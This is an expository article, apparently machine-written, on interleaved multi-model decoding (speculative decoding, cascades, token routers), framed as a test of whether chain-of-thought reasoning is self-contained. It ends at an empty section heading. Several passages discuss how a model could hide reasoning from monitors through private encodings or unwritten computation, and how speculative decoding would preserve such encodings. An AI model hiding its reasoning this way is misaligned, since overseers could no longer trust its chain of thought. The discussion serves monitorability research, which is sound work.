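# Interleaved multi-model decoding as a test of robust and self-contained reasoning

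## What one model receives when it continues another's text

Interleaved multi-model decoding means having two or more language models write parts of one text. A cheap model may write most of the words while an expensive one writes the difficult parts, or one model may stop halfway through a calculation and leave the rest to another. Engineers built most of these methods to save computing time or improve answers. A model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a hard problem, and these methods can also test whether that reasoning contains everything the answer depends on. If a second model can take over partway through and solve the problem, the text apparently contained what was needed. If the second model gets stuck, the text may lack something necessary, or may contain it in a form that only the first model can use.

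Safety researchers care about this because they want to read a model's reasoning and catch any plans to misbehave. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring fails if the model does the relevant thinking in an encoded form or without writing it down.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.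 The program then picks one token. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them so that very unlikely tokens seldom come up. If it picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

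For a response of three tokens to an input x, the probability of the whole is a product of such steps:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Longer responses add more factors, each of which depends only on the tokens before it, not on their source. Splicing is possible because the computation for y₃ is the same whether the model wrote y₁ and y₂ itself, as it does in ordinary use, or a person or another model wrote them.

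On problems that take several steps, models tend to do better if they write the steps down before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this written reasoning a chain of thought. In its example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered at once gave 27. After seeing a worked example of a similar problem, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got it right. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the improvement. They had models print a row of dots as long as the required equation or, in a separate test, give the reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than no reasoning, so for those models the content of the steps seems to have mattered. Newer reasoning models need no worked examples. They learn to write out their thinking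 from training that rewards correct answers, or from imitating other models' reasoning (Li and Goyal, 2025, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*).

A language model does a good deal of computation that never appears in its text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. For each new token, it also computes a query vector and blends in the values of earlier tokens according to how well its query matches their keys. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the program stores them instead of computing them again. *Transformers*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, presents this store, the key-value cache, purely as a way to avoid repeated work. The cache is also where a model can keep a result that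 it has worked out but not written down.

### What crosses a splice

A splice is a point in the text where the writer changes. The model that wrote the existing text is the provider, and the model that continues it, or answers from it, is the receiver. The existing text is the prefix, and the trajectory is the whole text, whoever wrote each part.

The receiver gets only the text of the question and the prefix, and computes its own keys and values from them with its own weights. It does not get the provider's cache, which the provider could rebuild by rereading the text from the start but a different model could not. Models from different families may also split the same sentence into different tokens, in which case only the characters are preserved. The text also omits the alternatives that the provider considered. For example, it contains "all" but not the probability of 0.33 that the provider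 gave to "the".

Some methods also pass numbers to the program that coordinates the models. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025), for instance, uses the small model's uncertainty to help flag unreliable choices by the large one. These numbers affect which token comes next, but each model still continues from text.

An experimenter can hand over a prefix in more than one way, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which control tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a software library for running models, warns that these control tokens can differ even between two models built from the same base, and that using the wrong ones makes a model perform drastically worse. To make a receiver continue a text, the experimenter puts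 the text at the start of the model's own turn and leaves off the token that would end the turn. Reasoning models also have a separate block for the chain of thought. This block stays open if the prefix goes into the reasoning field, but if the prefix goes into the ordinary reply, the template closes the block and the receiver can no longer reason inside it.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, base two test conditions on this difference. In the "force-answer" condition, they close the provider's reasoning, so the receiver has to answer from what it has. In the "free-generation" condition, they leave the reasoning open, and the receiver may continue it before answering. They also give each model its native template so that they don't mistake formatting errors for reasoning failures.

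These experiments need the provider's raw chain of thought and permission to write into the receiver's turn. Commercial services do not always grant either. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company returns its Claude models' reasoning as encrypted blocks to stop others from training on it. The readable version is a summary. According to Anthropic's *Messages* reference page, some models do not accept a prefilled turn. These restrictions probably help explain why the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cheng and colleagues used seven, and Li and Goyal used 15.

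### Ways of splicing

Li and Goyal write the general case compactly. A receiver M samples its remaining reasoning r and its answer a from

(r, a) ~ M( · | q, [r_own, r_other])

where q is the question, r_own is whatever M has already written and r_other is text from another writer. They leave the size of the pieces open. It can be a single token or thousands.

When models are combined token by token, much of the design work goes into deciding which model supplies the next token. *Select to Think* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a switch, typically set by some measure of uncertainty, that selects the most likely token from either the small model (0) or the large model (1). *Speculate, then Collaborate* (2025) has variants that use a fixed rule or a decision tree, while *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) trains a router to choose among specialised models at every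 step. In speculative decoding, by contrast, a draft model that needs less compute proposes several tokens, and the target model, whose output the user wants, checks them.

The value of a piece of text depends partly on which model has to continue it. In *FutureBridge* (2026), a selector pools the likeliest next tokens from a small and a large model, adds one of them to the text, and lets the small model continue. The paper defines the best token as the one from which the small model goes on to reach the right answer, which need not be the token the large model rates highest.

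At the other end of the scale, models exchange complete messages. In the debates that *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) uses, each model revises its answer after reading the others'. A router can also change models between turns of a conversation, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers notes. (Routing a whole question to one model involves no splice, since that model writes everything.)

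| Unit | What the receiver continues from | What decides when to switch | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The question and all tokens so far, often mostly its own | An uncertainty threshold, a rule, a trained router, or the target model's check of drafted tokens | Speculative decoding; *Select to Think*; *FutureBridge* |
| Sentence or reasoning step | The question and the steps already finished | A check on each drafted step, a confidence threshold, or fixed alternation | Step-level speculative reasoning; writing by turns |
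| Long prefix | The question and part or all of a chain of thought | The experimenter, who cuts the text at a chosen place | Cheng and colleagues; Li and Goyal |
| Agent turn | The question and other models' complete messages | A schedule of rounds, a router, or a fallback after a refusal | Debate; conversations that change models |

A single token from the provider tests very little of the provider's reasoning, because the receiver may have written nearly all the surrounding text. A long prefix tests much more of that reasoning at once, and it also gives the receiver far more text in the provider's style.

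### A worked example

A shop buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 45 pencils and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does it fill? The provider stops just before giving the answer. Here are two texts it might have written.

- Complete: "14 × 12 = 168 pencils. 168 − 45 = 123 pencils left. Now divide by 3."
- With a gap: "14 × 12 = 168 pencils. Take away the 45 sold. Now divide by 3."

Given the complete text, the receiver only has to compute 123 ÷ 3 = 41. It can also check the provider's work. If the provider had mistakenly written 133, the receiver could find the error by redoing the subtraction or by checking whether 133 is divisible by 3.

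To continue the text with the gap, the receiver first has to find 123. If it can keep writing, it can easily do this by writing 168 − 45 = 123 before going on. If it must answer at once, it has to do the subtraction and the division together in its activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it reads, and a small model may fail at that. The provider may have already computed 123 while writing "Take away the 45 sold", so that its cache held the number and it could give 41 immediately. The receiver reads the same words but has to compute 123 itself.

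The gap does little harm here because 168 and 45 are both visible to the receiver. It would do more harm if the missing step were hard. For example, if a provider had searched through hundreds of cases for the one number that satisfies some condition, and then wrote only "use that number", a receiver would have to repeat the search. Reasoning is therefore self-contained when the text includes what a *competent reader* needs to continue it, and whether a text meets that standard can depend on the reader.

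Emmons and colleagues face the same dependence on the reader's ability when they have a language model grade chains of thought. The model gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether the text contains the steps that lead to the answer) and legibility (whether the user can follow it). For the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 3 and 4, a full derivation from the Pythagorean theorem gets 4 for coverage, the arithmetic without the theorem gets 3, and "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2. A full derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility, though a receiver that knows German could presumably continue from it. On the problems they solved from hard benchmarks, five models from 2025 averaged between 95 and 99 per cent of the maximum coverage score. That is encouraging, but Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability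 determines which steps a text can skip and still get full marks. A strong receiver can similarly hide gaps in a text by filling in the missing steps.

### What success and failure can mean

When a competent receiver is given the question and the prefix, a correct answer is weak evidence that the prefix contained what the receiver needed, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that the prefix lacked something, because other explanations fit the same results.

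When the receiver succeeds:

- The text may have been sufficient. The receiver took 123 from the page and did the division.
- The receiver may have solved the problem alone, since it had the question too. In Cheng and colleagues' study the four receivers, working without any help, got between 41 and 63 per cent of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.
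- The receiver may have copied the answer. If the cut falls after "123 ÷ 3 = 41", there is nothing left to reason about. This is answer leakage, and Cheng and colleagues measured how often it accounts for success.

When the receiver fails:

- Information may be missing, because the provider did a step in its activations and never wrote it down.
- The text may carry the information in a private encoding. A provider whose training had tied some odd turn of phrase to the number 123 could write the phrase and later make use of it, while other readers saw only a strange remark. Paraphrase tests, which reword a text and keep its meaning, look for this.
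- The style may be unfamiliar. Most models learn to reason on their own, and another writer's text can look quite unlike anything they would produce. Li and Goyal found that receivers often failed even when the prefix already contained the correct answer: they rejected it and went off on a wrong path.
- The receiver may be too weak to do the remaining work, however well the provider wrote.

Successful transfer also leaves open whether the provider relied on its own text. The provider could have reached 41 in its activations and then written a tidy derivation it did not need. A receiver would continue from that derivation just as well, so Cheng and colleagues do not treat successful transfer as evidence that a chain of thought faithfully explains the model that wrote it.

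## Speculative decoding and what its acceptance record measures

In speculative decoding, a small draft model can write most of a text, yet every possible text has exactly the same probability as if the large target model had worked alone. The finished text therefore can't show whether one model can follow another's reasoning. The places where the target rejects a drafted token are more informative. Some newer variants don't preserve the target's probabilities exactly, and in those the two models do build on each other's work.

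### One round of drafting and checking

A large model generates text slowly because every new token requires a full pass through its weights, and the hardware spends most of that pass fetching the weights from memory. Scoring a handful of existing tokens takes about as long as producing one, since the model can process them in parallel. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, used this to sample from a large model with fewer passes. Leviathan and colleagues independently had the same idea.

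Let p be the target's probabilities for the next token and q the draft model's. (Papers disagree on the letters, and Chen and colleagues use them the other way round.) One round goes as follows, in the notation of Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*:

1. The draft model writes K tokens one after another, and the program stores the distribution q behind each of them.
2. The target reads all K tokens in a single pass. This gives its own distribution p at each position, plus one for the position after the last draft.
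3. Going from left to right, the program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and all later drafts. It draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is the positive part of p − q, scaled to add up to one: max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y)).
5. If all K drafts pass, the program draws one extra token from p at the following position, which the target has already computed.

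A round therefore adds between 1 and K + 1 tokens with one pass of the target. Chen and colleagues tried this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that took 14.1 milliseconds per token. Adding a draft model with 4 billion parameters, which took 1.8 milliseconds per token, let them generate text 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Chinchilla scored 47.0 per cent with speculative decoding and 45.1 per cent without it, which they treat as equivalent.

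Suppose that the text so far is the pencil calculation up to "123 pencils left", and that only three tokens can come next.

| | "Now" | "So" | "Wait" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target, p | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Residual distribution | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
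| Added after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes "Now" twice as often as the target would, so the program rejects half of those proposals. It reassigns the resulting 0.3 of probability to "So" and "Wait", which the draft model proposes too rarely. The output matches p exactly because the program draws replacements from this residual. If it drew them from p itself, "Now" could be drawn again after being rejected, and the output would be (0.39, 0.45, 0.16). Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, note that many systems use this shortcut anyway.

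The general proof is short. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), and the program keeps it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so x arrives by acceptance with probability min(p(x), q(x)). The total chance of a rejection is whatever remains:

1 − Σ min(p(y), q(y)) = Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

This is also the denominator of the residual distribution, so the two cancel, and x arrives by replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

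min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The same argument applies at the next position, whatever prefix the program has kept, and so to whole texts.

Chordiya checked the result on two small Qwen models by comparing about 9,200 tokens generated with speculative decoding to the same number generated without it, and found no detectable difference in how often each token occurred. The guarantee holds only up to rounding error. On one hardware set-up, scoring the same tokens in a batch of five instead of one at a time shifted the target model's scores by up to about 0.1, enough to change which token scored highest when the top scores were nearly tied.

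### Why exact speculation cannot test transfer

In Meng's experiments (*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model supplied about four out of five tokens in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter target model. The resulting text was still a sample from the target model, so a worse draft model would have slowed generation without changing the expected accuracy. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that either model could use the other's reasoning.

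Speculative decoding would also preserve a private encoding in the target's text. If the target uses a certain wording to encode the number 123, a draft model that lacks this habit will often propose something else, but rejections and replacements make the wording as frequent as it would be if the target were decoding alone. Hidden computation is also preserved, because the target processes every accepted token itself and keeps its own key-value cache for the whole text, from which the program removes only the entries for rejected drafts.

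Any trace such a habit leaves will be in the record of rejections. The draft model would keep predicting the wrong token at the same kind of place, for no reason a reader could see in the text.

### What a rejection measures

The chance that the target accepts a drafted token is the overlap of the two distributions, Σ min(p(x), q(x)). This equals 1 minus their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. In the example, the distance is half of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3, so the chance of acceptance is 0.7.

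*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends this to whole texts. The expected number of rejections is the sum of the distances at all positions, averaged over the prefixes that the target model would generate. The paper also proves that no other accept-or-reject rule of this type can reject less often and still reproduce p. Rejections under the exact rule therefore reflect disagreement between the models, not an inefficient rule.

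The disagreement is local, however. The draft model starts from a prefix that the target has accepted, and it generates at most K tokens before the target checks them. It could agree with the target on 95 per cent of tokens and still be unable to solve the problem, if the other 5 per cent determine the solution.

Published acceptance rates also need careful reading, because the share of drafted tokens that the target keeps depends on K. If each token has a 0.7 chance of passing and K is 4, the target keeps on average 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ ≈ 1.77 of the 4 drafted tokens, or 44 per cent. The program discards most of the others untested because the target rejected an earlier token. In Chordiya's fastest configuration, the share fell from 69.7 per cent at K = 1 to 37.8 per cent at K = 6.

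Under greedy decoding, acceptance depends only on whether the two models have the same most likely token. In the example, the draft model would always propose "Now" and the target would always choose "So", so every proposal would be rejected even though the distributions have an overlap of 0.7. In *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, Sharma (2026) worked out how far q must move from p before a greedy rejection becomes possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from p. Sharma's formula gives a minimum of about 0.46 if the target's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. The minimum is 0.025 for 0.5 and 0.3, and only 0.00025 for 0.41 and 0.39. A greedy rejection is therefore strong evidence of disagreement when the target was confident, but almost no evidence when its top two tokens were about equally likely.

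### Rejections in reasoning text

Meng's study gives the most detailed account of where rejections occur in a chain of thought. The target was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, working on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Meng paired it with two 1.5-billion-parameter draft models, a reasoning model from the same series and an ordinary instruction-following model, and logged about 1.78 million rounds with K = 5.

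The target model accepted at least 93 per cent of numbers and arithmetic operators in every configuration. Rejections clustered on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it stops to reconsider. When Meng sampled at the usual temperature, the expected acceptance rate for these words was 0.79 for the sibling draft model and 0.44 for the instruction model.

The high acceptance rate for numbers is mild evidence against hidden computation. If the target regularly worked out results in its activations and wrote down only the outcome, a draft model about a fifth of its size should often mispredict the numbers. But many numbers in a worked solution probably repeat earlier text or follow easily from it, and a high average could hide failures on the few that matter. The two models also come from the same series, so they may share habits that would be hard for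 an unrelated model to follow.

Meng found no decline in acceptance over the first 8,000 tokens of greedy decoding or the first 12,000 of sampling, although the models might be expected to diverge as a chain of thought gets longer and the target's reasoning grows more idiosyncratic. Acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of each solution, partly because later text contains more routine calculation.

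High acceptance does not mean good reasoning either. In 46 of the 500 greedy runs, the target used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed, typically by checking its own work over and over. All 46 runs ended in a wrong answer, yet acceptance in them was close to 99 per cent because a draft model can easily predict repetitive text.

Meng also tried to reduce the rejections by training the sibling draft model on more than 10,000 correct solutions. After ordinary training, the draft model picked the target's most probable word at reflection points 6.4 percentage points more often, but the number of tokens accepted per round did not increase. Perhaps the target gives several words similar probabilities at these points, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

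### Style, difficulty and temperature

A high rejection rate has many ordinary causes. Meng's two draft models are the same size, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.44 on reflection words must come from how their makers trained them. The instruction model presumably had little training in interrupting itself. *Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification*, a 2025 paper on matching drafts to their target, cites earlier evidence that even a high-quality draft does poorly if it does not match the target's distribution. The target model can therefore reject a sound step because the wording is unfamiliar.

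Stock phrases can raise acceptance even when the target model is uncertain. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, compared four kinds of task using a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 target. Chat had the highest acceptance (0.565), although the target was least certain there, with an average entropy (a measure of how widely it spread its probability) of 1.25. Algebra had the lowest acceptance (0.518), with an entropy of 1.15. Abdellatif's explanation is that both models have learned the same conversational formulas, whereas the small one is less reliable at picking the correct number or symbol. The differences are modest and come from a single pair of models writing at most 64 tokens per prompt.

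Harder or more open-ended tasks tend to produce more rejections. Across ten benchmarks, *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.85 between a task's average entropy and its acceptance rate. Abdellatif found correlations of only −0.15 to −0.20 for individual tokens. Entropy thus seems to predict a benchmark's rejection rate much better than it predicts which tokens the target will reject. The same noise affects any attempt to use a small model's surprise to detect encoded text.

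The measured effect of temperature, which controls how random sampling is, depends mostly on the statistic used. As Meng raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate at which the sibling draft's reflection words matched the target's most probable word fell from 0.71 to 0.52, while the expected acceptance of the same words rose from 0.79 to 0.81. A researcher who counted only matches would have seen a breakdown in agreement that the distributions did not show.

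Style doesn't affect the comparison if both distributions come from the same model. In Valluri and colleagues' method, a reasoning model drafts its answer partway through its chain of thought, continues reasoning, and then checks the draft against the probabilities it assigns after the full chain. Any rejection must come from the reasoning in between. They found that drafts became useful only after a substantial part of the chain. In structured tasks such as coding, however, the model often settled on the overall structure of the answer early.

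### Relaxed rules for single tokens

Some engineers speed up decoding by accepting tokens that the exact rule would reject. The output then follows a mixture instead of the target's distribution. Yin and colleagues proved that, at a single position, the chance of rejection plus the smallest achievable distance between the output distribution and p always equals the total variation distance between p and q. In the example, cutting the chance of rejection from 0.3 to 0.2 puts the output distribution at least 0.1 away from the target's.

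*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out which distribution each common rule really samples from. Applied to the example, where the target's own distribution is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), its formulas give these results:

| Rule | When the program accepts a drafted token x | Output for "Now", "So", "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.75 | With probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓ·q(x))) | 0.40, 0.43, 0.17 |
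| Interpolation, half and half | As in the exact rule, with the average of p and q in place of p | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 |
| Learned judge | Always if p(x) ≥ q(x) or if the judge approves x; otherwise as in the exact rule | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 if the judge approves "Now" |
| Truncation | Whenever p(x) is at least half the target's top probability | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

Under truncation, the target model only determines which tokens are allowed. The draft model's probabilities determine which of those is picked, so "So", the target's most probable token, comes up only a third of the time, and "Wait" disappears. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* tested a truncation rule from speculative cascades, which combine drafting with rules for deferring to the larger model. It found a loss of 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 6.67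 points on AIME, a set of competition problems. Lenience did better because it caps the probability of any token that the draft model rates as much more likely than the target does. On a programming benchmark, the cap alone kept the success rate at 75 to 76 per cent, while a rule that blended the two distributions at such tokens scored between 50 and 66 per cent.

Relaxation can also change how a model reasons. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five relaxed rules on 12 model pairs and six benchmarks. At the loosest settings, the target accepted an average of 1.34 times as many tokens per round, but the texts became an average of 1.54 times as long, although a few extreme cases raised the length average and the median was 1.08. Accuracy fell by two points or more in 198 of 300 graded comparisons. In one of the largest drops, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME fell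 from 70 to 23 per cent.

Under the rules that accepted the most tokens, the target tended to assign low probability to the additional tokens, and much of the extra length was in the chain of thought. On grade-school problems, the model often kept generating text after it had written the correct answer. This suggests that a receiver can go wrong because of a few words it would not have generated, even when the text contains all the information it needs. However, at the lower temperature recommended for Qwen3-8B, three of the five rules no longer lengthened the text on the two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues rechecked.

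Milder relaxation can be nearly harmless. *Hibana* (2026) multiplies p/q by about 1.65, but only for tokens that are among the target's most probable and close in probability to the top one. The target then accepted 26 to 43 per cent more tokens per pass, with no clear loss of accuracy. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* describes a method that departs from the exact rule and often outperforms the target working alone, which exact speculation can do only by chance.

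### Accepting whole steps

A reasoning step can be useful without matching the large model's wording, so several systems let the small model write complete steps. In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a small reasoning model proposes the next step, usually about a sentence long. The large model reads the step and scores it from 0 to 9 with a single token. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 7, the step stays. Otherwise the large model writes the step itself. The check takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

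The two models in SpecReason exchange only text, so it is also an unplanned test of how well one model can read another's reasoning. Pan and colleagues paired two large models of 32 billion parameters with two small ones of 1.5 billion on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The small models wrote 36.5 to 80.0 per cent of the steps. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 0.4 to 9.0 per cent higher than with the large model alone.

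Pan and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to length. Small models write shorter reasoning, so the mixed text more often reaches an answer before the token limit. In the pairing with the largest gains, the advantage on AIME fell from 16.2 per cent with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 4.7 per cent with 8,192. This is little evidence that two models reason better than one, but the handovers between them evidently did little harm.

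This result depends a good deal on the scoring step, which removes steps that the large model rates as wrong or useless. When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 7 to 3, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 59.4 per cent on a sample of MATH problems, from 50.7 to 33.1 on science questions and from 39.3 to 22.3 on AIME. The additional steps accepted at the lower threshold were presumably worse in content, not just in style, since accuracy fell most where the small model was furthest behind.

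A private encoding could also work here. If the large model wrote an encoded step, the small model might not understand it, but the step would stay in the text for the large model to use at its next turn. All four models descend from the Qwen family, which may also have made the handovers easier. When Pan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama, they had to set a stricter threshold to maintain accuracy, and the small model's share of the steps fell from 40.8 to 23.2 per cent. They attribute this to the larger model's weaker judgement, but the experiment does not distinguish that from unfamiliarity with the small model's text.

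Later systems mostly change which model judges the steps and how. *Vanguard* (2026) describes a general form in which the small model offers several candidate steps and a judge picks one or rejects them all. In *ConfSpec* (2026), the small model compares its own step with one from the large model and passes the decision to the large model only when its own confidence is low. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) argues that language models are biased and unreliable graders, and proposes using the target model's internal states instead. However, Pan and colleagues found that their large model's scores tracked those of a separate model trained to grade mathematical steps, especially for poor steps.

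Yang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Thinking*, reverse the division of labour. The small model writes by default, and the large one steps in at the moments of reconsideration where Meng's rejections cluster. The program watches for paragraph breaks, after which most of these moments occur, and checks the next sentence for keywords. It brings in the large model in three situations:

- The sentence affirms or questions the previous thought, with words such as "yes" or "wait".
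- The sentence announces a check, with words such as "verify".
- The small model has doubted itself too many times. The program then inserts a prompt to look for wrong steps, and the large model continues from there.

Each time, the large model writes a fixed number of tokens and hands back. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with help from one of 32 billion were as follows:

| Benchmark | Small model alone | With help | Takeover rate |
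|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 19% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.8% | 41.9% | 17% |
| MATH500 | 83.2% | 89.4% | 19% |
| AMC23 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 21% |

The small model could evidently make use of short passages from a much stronger writer. The texts also became shorter on all four benchmarks, so part of the benefit may come from breaking up fruitless loops rather than from the content of the inserted passages. Yang and colleagues did not test the two separately. A 14-billion-parameter helper did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one on AIME, and on AMC23 it raised accuracy by 10 points instead of 5. On GPQA, the small model with help still scored far below the 61.6 per cent that the 32-billion-parameter model achieved alone, so having the larger model write about a sixth of the text at selected moments was not enough to pass on most of its ability.

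## Cascades and token routing between a weaker and a stronger model

In a cascade, a weaker model generates the text and a stronger one takes over only when a deferral rule is triggered. Unlike exact speculative decoding, a cascade is not designed to reproduce the stronger model's distribution, so the quality of its output depends on how well the two models build on each other's text. In several recent experiments, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose steeply even though a stronger model wrote only a few per cent of the tokens. Some researchers conclude that a reasoning model's advantage lies in a small number of decisions and that the weaker model can do the rest. The results are consistent with that interpretation, but a stronger model can also convey a lot of information in a few well-chosen tokens.

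### Deferral rules

The simplest cascade works on whole questions. The weaker model writes a complete answer. If it gave that answer too low a probability, the program discards it and sends the question to the stronger model.

Other cascades hand single reasoning steps to the large model. SpecReason does this when the large model gives a step a low score. In SplitReason, which *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes, a strong model marks the difficult steps in training texts, and the small model learns to write a special token that hands over to the large model when it reaches a difficult step.

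Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, set out the version that works on single tokens. As before, q stands for the weaker model's probabilities for the next token and p for the stronger model's. Under Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, the stronger model writes the next token whenever

max q(v) < 1 − α,

that is, whenever the weaker model's favourite token is not probable enough. The weaker model then resumes. A higher α means fewer deferrals.

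Chow's rule ignores the stronger model, which may be no better at that point. Ideally, the program would defer when the weaker model's expected error exceeds the stronger model's expected error plus a cost α for using it. Nobody knows the correct next token in advance, so the program estimates each error as one minus the model's confidence in its favourite token. Putting these estimates into the comparison gives the difference rule:

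max q(v) < max p(v) − α.

In the previous section's pencil example, the weaker model's distribution q was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the stronger model's distribution p was (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for "Now", "So" and "Wait". Chow's rule defers here if α is below 0.4. The difference rule never defers, because the weaker model is more confident in "Now" (0.6) than the stronger one is in "So" (0.5). The difference rule depends on how well each model's confidence reflects its accuracy, so it will keep the weaker model's token when that model is confidently wrong.

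The difference rule also needs the stronger model's probabilities at every step, which defeats the purpose of a cascade that runs one token at a time. Speculative cascades avoid this problem by drafting and checking as in speculative decoding, but with a different target in the accept-or-reject test. The target is q where the rule keeps the weaker model's choice, so the draft always passes, and p where the rule defers to the stronger model.

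According to Narasimhan and colleagues' analysis, the best rule for this arrangement multiplies the penalty α by the total variation distance between p and q. This makes sense because the distance is the probability that a deferral leads to a rejection, and a deferral that changes nothing should carry no penalty.

Narasimhan and colleagues tried token-level cascades on translation and summarisation with two sizes of T5, an older family of language models. Over a range of deferral rates, the difference rule gave better output than the large model alone. One likely reason they mention is that a cascade works as an ensemble, since the smaller model does better on some inputs and the rule can keep its tokens for those inputs. A mixed text that beats the stronger model's own output is therefore not necessarily evidence that either model understood the other's reasoning.

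### Routers that learn when to ask

A confidence threshold treats uncertainty between "so" and "thus", which hardly matters, the same as uncertainty between adding and subtracting, which can change the answer. Several systems are trained to distinguish these cases, and they differ mainly in what they are trained on.

- Co-LLM, from 2024, learns a joint policy for several models, with an added controller that decides which of them writes.
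- CITER trains a separate small network to score every token, using reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer and the cost of getting it.
- RelayLLM has no separate controller. The small model learns to write a command that calls the large one.
- R2R trains a router on labels that mark whether a particular token would have changed the course of the reasoning.

In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the small model's command includes a number n. The large model writes the next n tokens, and then the small model resumes. The two models read slightly different texts because the program removes the commands from the large model's copy only.

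Training has two stages. Huang and colleagues first insert commands at random places in the small model's own writing, to teach it the format. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on how a group of attempts at the same problem turned out:

- If at least one attempt succeeded without help, every unaided success earns 1.5. A success with help earns 1 minus the large model's share of the tokens.
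- If only attempts with help succeeded, an attempt that never called for help loses a point.
- If every attempt failed, those that called for help still earn a small reward.

With Qwen3-8B as the helper, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5 to 49.5 per cent, while the helper wrote 1.07 per cent of the tokens. The helper alone scored 54.1 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a helper brought the small model to 44.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues blocked calls to the helper after training, the small model averaged about 44.2 per cent, calculated from their reported scores. Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary training therefore came from the helper's tokens, although blocking the calls may also have handicapped a model that had learned to rely on them.

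Huang and colleagues also tested other helpers. Accuracy was highest with the helper used in training and slightly lower with a larger, 14-billion-parameter model. Even helpers weaker than the trained small model gave better results than no helper. The researchers suggest that the small model had adapted to interruptions. Whatever the reason, a weaker helper can hardly have contributed better decisions, so an improvement after a takeover doesn't by itself measure the helper's knowledge.

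### How R2R labels a difference

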